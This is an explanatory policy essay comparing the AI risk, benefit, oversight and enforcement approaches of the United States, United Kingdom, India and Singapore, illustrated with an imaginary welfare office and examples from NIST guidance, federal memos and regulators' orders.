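Besides deciding whether to require human oversight of AI systems, a government has to decide how much AI it wants people to use and how much harm it will accept to get the benefits. The United States, the United Kingdom, India and Singapore all want people to use more AI, and they rely mainly on guidance and laws written for other purposes to govern it.

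The main American documents are the risk framework from the standards agency NIST (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan (July 2025) and M-25-21, a memo from the White House budget office (April 2025). The British government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, in 2023 and its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. India issued its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025, and Singapore issued a framework for AI agents in January 2026.

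| | United States | United Kingdom | India | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does risk lie? | In the whole system (NIST); in the model (2026 controls) | Mostly in the use | In misuse, flawed systems and wider effects | In what an agent is able to do |
| Does some risk remain? | Yes, and trying to remove it all can backfire | Yes, but not using AI is also risky | Yes, and innovation breaks ties | Yes, so firms should limit the damage in advance |
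| Which benefits count? | Growth, security, a lead over rivals | Growth, better public services | Inclusive growth | Productivity, confident adoption |
| What should people control? | High-impact federal decisions | Whatever each regulator requires | Systems that could escape control | Important or irreversible actions |
| Who can stop a deployment? | Federal agencies, regulators, the Commerce Department | Existing regulators | Ministries and sector regulators | Firms and sector regulators |

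### NIST's framework in the welfare office

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and applies to any industry. Its socio-technical premise, stated in the *Executive Summary* (2023), is that both risks and benefits come from how a system's technology interacts with the way people use it, its operators, other AI systems and the surrounding society.

The framework divides the work into four functions, which the imaginary welfare agency could apply like this:

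| Function | What the organisation does | In the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and assigns responsibility | Names a manager who answers for wrongful refusals |
| Map | Describes the setting and the people affected | Records the ten-minute target and the claimants who would miss their rent |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its results | Has experts recheck a sample of refusals |
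| Manage | Ranks the risks and acts on them | Restores the half hour per file, or suspends the model |

The premise matters most during mapping. If the agency's analysts never write down the ten-minute target, they will probably test caseworkers without it and get measurements that look fine.

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) warns that risk measured in a laboratory may differ from risk in real use, and that risk can grow as a system changes. Developers and the organisations that buy from them may also measure risk differently, and a buyer may not realise that its own use creates dangers the developer never considered.

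NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely "can be counterproductive in practice", because some failures will happen anyway and the attempt uses up resources. If the welfare agency spent its whole safety budget on the last 15 wrongful refusals in one programme, it might have nothing left for a second programme that was still making 120. The warning is about how to divide safety spending and doesn't justify spending nothing.

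The framework also sets no risk tolerance, meaning the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to reach its goals. NIST leaves this limit to law, industry practice and the organisation itself. Two welfare agencies could therefore both follow the framework through all four functions and find the same 120 lasting wrongful refusals in 10,000 claims, yet reach opposite decisions because one had set its limit at 20 and the other at 150. NIST concedes that where nobody can settle on a tolerance, a risk management framework may not yet be usable.

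If a system's risk is unacceptable, NIST wants organisations to safely stop building and using it "until risks can be sufficiently managed". It gives three examples of unacceptable risk: significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or the risk is catastrophic. These examples roughly limit organisations' freedom to choose how much risk to tolerate. The agency with a limit of 150 should arguably stop using its system, since claimants are already losing their income.

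Read literally, the example of catastrophic risk would also halt work on the most advanced models, because their developers often say that the technology could cause a catastrophe. But those developers can judge for themselves whether the risks are "sufficiently managed", so they could continue. Nobody can enforce the passage, and NIST acknowledges that using the framework will not by itself give an organisation the right incentives.

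### A new name and a new draft

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST now does so. The order changes the wording, but existing legal definitions stay the same for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals.

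Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical mind that surpasses people at almost everything (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The US bank regulator OCC (2026) now uses the term, shortened to "SI", for tools that banks use in credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service, while some other agencies still write "AI". A reader who finds "SI risk" in a federal document has to check whether it means a bank's chatbot or a system that might escape human control, because the two call for very different precautions.

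On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. The announcement's graphic still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, but an organisation can do all four for a model while ignoring the people around it. A better indication that the socio-technical premise has survived would be a statement in the final version that risk depends partly on who operates a system and in what social setting. Without that statement, the welfare agency's analysts would have less reason to map the ten-minute target.

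The AI Action Plan had already directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST can remove those terms and still examine who is harmed. But if organisations conclude they no longer need to compare effects on different groups, they could miss hazards like the one in the Netherlands, where dual nationality was grounds for suspicion.

### Four answers to where risk lies

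American policies differ in where they locate risk. NIST locates it in the whole system, while M-25-21, a memo that binds federal agencies, locates it in how AI is used. Under the memo, a use is "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. Like the European court's test in the SCHUFA case, this depends on how heavily people rely on the output, so an agency shouldn't be able to avoid the label just by having an official sign off. Measures from 2026 focus on a few advanced models before their release, regardless of intended use.

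Britain promised in its AI white paper to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot that handles customer requests for an online clothes shop needs lighter rules than a similar one that helps with medical diagnosis. Yet Britain also funds its AI Security Institute to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, which makes sense only if some of the risk is already in the model.

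The most socio-technical of the British documents is *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025), a Government Communications guide for officials who introduce AI at work. In it, the team behind Assist, a writing tool approved for use across government, describes risks that arise from ordinary decisions by well-meaning people. In one imaginary case, a manager named Robert cuts his staff because he assumes that AI can do their work. The remaining staff must run the AI and do everything it can't, and they are afraid to complain. In another, an employee named Marco finds that automating his easy tasks has removed the only rest in his day.

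Sarah, a third character, uses AI to sift job applications. Her organisation bought the tool, made the training optional and told managers to check its scores. She assumes her employer wouldn't have supplied an unreliable tool, so she approves every score that seems plausible without asking for a second opinion. If the tool is biased, each of these choices makes the bias more likely to affect applicants. Better training data might reduce that bias, but it wouldn't help Marco or Robert's team.

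India's guidelines list sources of risk including malicious use, biased systems, lack of transparency, threats to national security and loss of control. They divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users according to their role and the level of risk. They also call for a method of assessing risk based on evidence of harm in India. This method would help India avoid copying another country's concerns, but it gives little guidance on harms that have not yet happened anywhere.

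Singapore's framework is narrower because it covers only AI agents. It asks firms to consider what data and outside systems an agent can reach, whether it can change information or only read it, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. By these criteria, an agent that summarises benefit claims would be much safer than one that can cancel payments, even if both ran on the same model. These factors are close to Perrow's idea of coupling, and a firm can change them without retraining the model.

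### What officials count as a benefit

The British white paper is the clearest on how to weigh risks against benefits. It says that regulators should weigh the risks of using AI against the opportunities missed by not using it, and that failing to use AI in safety-critical work can itself be dangerous.

Suppose a hospital misses 50 urgent cases a year. With an AI that sorts referrals, it would miss 38: 30 that it would have missed anyway and 8 new mistakes caused by the AI. An inspector who counts only the harm caused by AI would find 8 injured patients, while one who also counts the harm it prevents would find 12 fewer missed cases overall. The second count is the right one for deciding whether to use the tool, provided that the hospital couldn't get the same improvement by hiring another nurse. The 8 patients still deserve an explanation, since they would have been fine without the AI.

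The AI Opportunities Action Plan counts benefits on a much larger scale. When ministers launched it, they cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could eventually be worth an average of £47 billion a year to Britain over a decade. The plan recommends that regulators report each year on how they have helped innovation. It suggests that, if this doesn't work, the government consider a central body with "a higher risk tolerance". Unlike NIST, which declines to set a risk tolerance, the plan would raise the tolerance, but it doesn't say what the current level is or how far it should rise. In October 2025 the government proposed an "AI Growth Lab", in which firms could test products under temporarily relaxed rules.

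American officials present the benefits of AI as the prize in a race. According to the White House website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, whoever builds the largest "ecosystem" will set global standards and "reap the economic and security rewards". Under this framing, every month of testing sets back the nation as well as the developer. The benefit also depends on a country's rank, unlike better hospitals, which many countries can have at once.

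The AI Action Plan takes some risks seriously, often because they hold back adoption. It notes that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are poorly understood, which makes them hard to use where lives are at stake, and it recommends research on interpreting and controlling them.

India's guidelines include the principle of "innovation over restraint", but this puts responsible innovation ahead of caution only when other things are equal. In the welfare office, they would not be equal if one option led to 15 wrongful refusals and the other to 120. But officials rarely have such exact figures, and when the harm is uncertain they may treat unequal options as equal. India wants AI to bring inclusive growth and wider access to services, and its government subsidises computing power for local developers.

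Singapore's government hopes that a clear framework will make firms confident enough to adopt AI agents. It therefore presents safeguards as a way to get the benefits, with less emphasis on their drawbacks. This is often right. For example, a bank that can limit what an agent does may be willing to use one for work it would otherwise do manually.

National totals are of little use in judging a particular system. The welfare agency's model does not add to the £47 billion simply because it is AI, and its contribution may be negative if it mostly stops payments to honest people. The benefits are also easier to quantify from the available evidence than the risks. Government Communications reports that Assist has saved thousands of hours across more than 200 public bodies, but it illustrates the hidden risks only with stories about imaginary employees.

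### How much they expect of human control

The memo M-25-21 has the most specific American rules on human control. For high-impact uses, a federal agency must test the system before launch, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. As part of the impact assessment, a particular official must formally accept the remaining risk and take responsibility for it. Unlike Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the memo puts these duties on the organisation that sets the workload.

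The memo does not cover national security systems, and limited pilots can skip the minimum practices. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. An emergency can justify a waiver, but the official who grants it works for the agency that wants to use the system.

The OCC's guidance tells bank examiners to look at both "human in the loop" controls and "human on the loop" controls, in which a person watches the system and can step in but doesn't approve each action. It also sorts uses into illustrative risk tiers. This approach suits banks better than a single rule would, since staff can't approve every card payment.

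Government Communications is much more sceptical of human oversight than most official bodies. In its toolkit, it argues that technical safeguards, a human in the loop and disclaimers are all useful but insufficient. It compares disclaimers to food labels that people with nut allergies overlook. A reviewer needs time, relevant expertise, and either authority or enough security at work to challenge an output.

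The toolkit reports that, in studies of judges who saw algorithmic bail recommendations, 90% of human overrides added bias. The figure probably comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. That result concerns judges' accuracy rather than the share of overrides that added bias. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, which gives courts a reason to find out what those judges know. The toolkit's version would instead suggest that overriding is nearly always a mistake.

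Singapore's framework asks firms to choose checkpoints where an agent must wait for a person's approval, such as before a large payment or an irreversible action. It recognises automation bias and advises firms to audit whether these approvals are effective. Such audits would show firms whether their reviewers catch problems, which most of the laws in the previous section do not require them to check. India's guidelines recommend human oversight mainly to guard against loss of control, and leave the details largely to industry and sector regulators.

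The test in British law is now whether human involvement in an automated decision was meaningful. None of the four governments sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch.

### Who has really stopped something?

National AI policies usually give the organisation that uses an AI system the first duty to stop it. NIST asks organisations to do this, and M-25-21 requires federal agencies to discontinue high-impact uses that do not meet the minimum practices. Under Singapore's framework, firms should plan how they would take a faulty agent offline. But the organisation that has to stop a system may also be expecting savings from it, as with Robodebt.

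Outside bodies with the power to intervene mostly got it from older laws:

| Country | Who acted | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Information Commissioner's Office, February 2024 | Ordered Serco Leisure to stop scanning the faces and fingerprints of more than 2,000 staff to record attendance |
| United States | Federal Trade Commission, December 2023 | Banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years |
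| India | Reserve Bank of India, April 2024 | Barred Kotak Mahindra Bank from taking on new customers online because of weak IT systems |
| Singapore | Monetary Authority of Singapore, November 2023 | Made DBS Bank pause non-essential IT changes for six months after repeated outages |

Both bank cases involved ordinary software, but nothing in them suggests that the regulators would have been weaker if the fault had been in an AI. The banks also needed their regulators' goodwill every day, which gave them a strong reason to comply. A company that sells AI companions or writing tools often has no such regulator.

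Enforcement against AI products depends on how a government currently weighs their benefits. The AI Action Plan directed the Federal Trade Commission to review earlier cases that might burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the commission cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a writing service it had accused of making fake customer reviews easy to produce. The software had not changed, but the commission now gave more weight to the drawbacks of restricting a general-purpose tool.

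Stated principles differed most from the actual use of power in the American treatment of advanced models. A June 2026 executive order proposed a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of one of its models at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice.

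Officials continued to speak of cooperation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported in late September that the vice president had praised the administration for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But a company that has seen a competitor lose its best products for 19 days may feel some pressure to agree to government requests.

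Speed is an advantage of this approach. No other power discussed here has taken a leading model off the market within days. But the arrangement is mostly secret, unlike the public, non-binding NIST framework, so outsiders cannot tell what risk the government saw, what benefits it set against that risk or why 19 days was long enough. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost nobody knows what the framework contains. After the campaign group Protect Democracy sued, the government released 132 pages of records, which Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, considered a very partial disclosure. Some secrecy is reasonable if the tests cover weapons or hacking, but the government could still publish who decides, how a company can appeal and what kinds of harm count.

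India's government has also gone beyond guidance at times. In March 2024 its IT ministry advised large platforms to get permission before offering unreliable or under-tested AI models to the public, and dropped the demand two weeks later after developers objected. In February 2026, three months after issuing guidelines in which it saw no need for a separate AI law, the government used its existing internet rules to require labels on AI-generated media and cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful content to three hours. Such a deadline can limit the spread of a faked video, but it leaves reviewers little time to decide whether the content is unlawful, and deleting everything reported is the safest choice for the company.

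Britain's AI Security Institute has expertise that few regulators can match, but the government set it up as a research body, not a regulator. If its testers found a dangerous capability in a model, they could warn the developer and ministers. An existing regulator could act only if the model's use fell within its field.

### Is there evidence that any of this reduced harm?

There is very little evidence on the policies themselves, and no published study compares harm under one of these frameworks with harm in similar organisations that did not use it. This is partly because the frameworks are new and partly because governments introduced them in ways that make comparison difficult. For example, M-25-21 gave every federal agency the same one-year deadline. If the budget office had started with a randomly chosen half of the agencies, it could have compared their errors and appeals with those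 of the rest.

Individual orders provide better but uneven evidence. The British order made Serco Leisure stop an intrusive practice. The Rite Aid ban came more than three years after the company stopped using the system. It may have deterred other shops, but it came too late to help the customers whom staff had wrongly treated as shoplifters.

Counting incidents before and after a policy will not soon show whether the policy worked. A country might record 20 serious AI failures one year and 10 the next. If the true rate hadn't changed, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in ten. Reporting may also have changed, and a policy designed to spread AI can increase total harm even as each system becomes safer. The counts themselves would be unreliable without better evidence on each incident, and NIST lists evidence collection as future work.

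NIST also notes that an organisation needs to know how well people did a job to judge a system that replaces them, and that comparable figures are hard to get because AI does tasks differently. Many public bodies have never measured their own error rates. An agency that introduces AI without first measuring its error rates will not be able to show later whether AI made things better or worse.

Assist would be a convenient place to begin because its developers already estimate the hours it saves. They could also have someone check random samples of documents written with and without it against official sources. If the tool saves 1,000 hours but officials spend 400 of them correcting its mistakes, the benefit is 600 hours, less whatever harm the uncorrected mistakes do.
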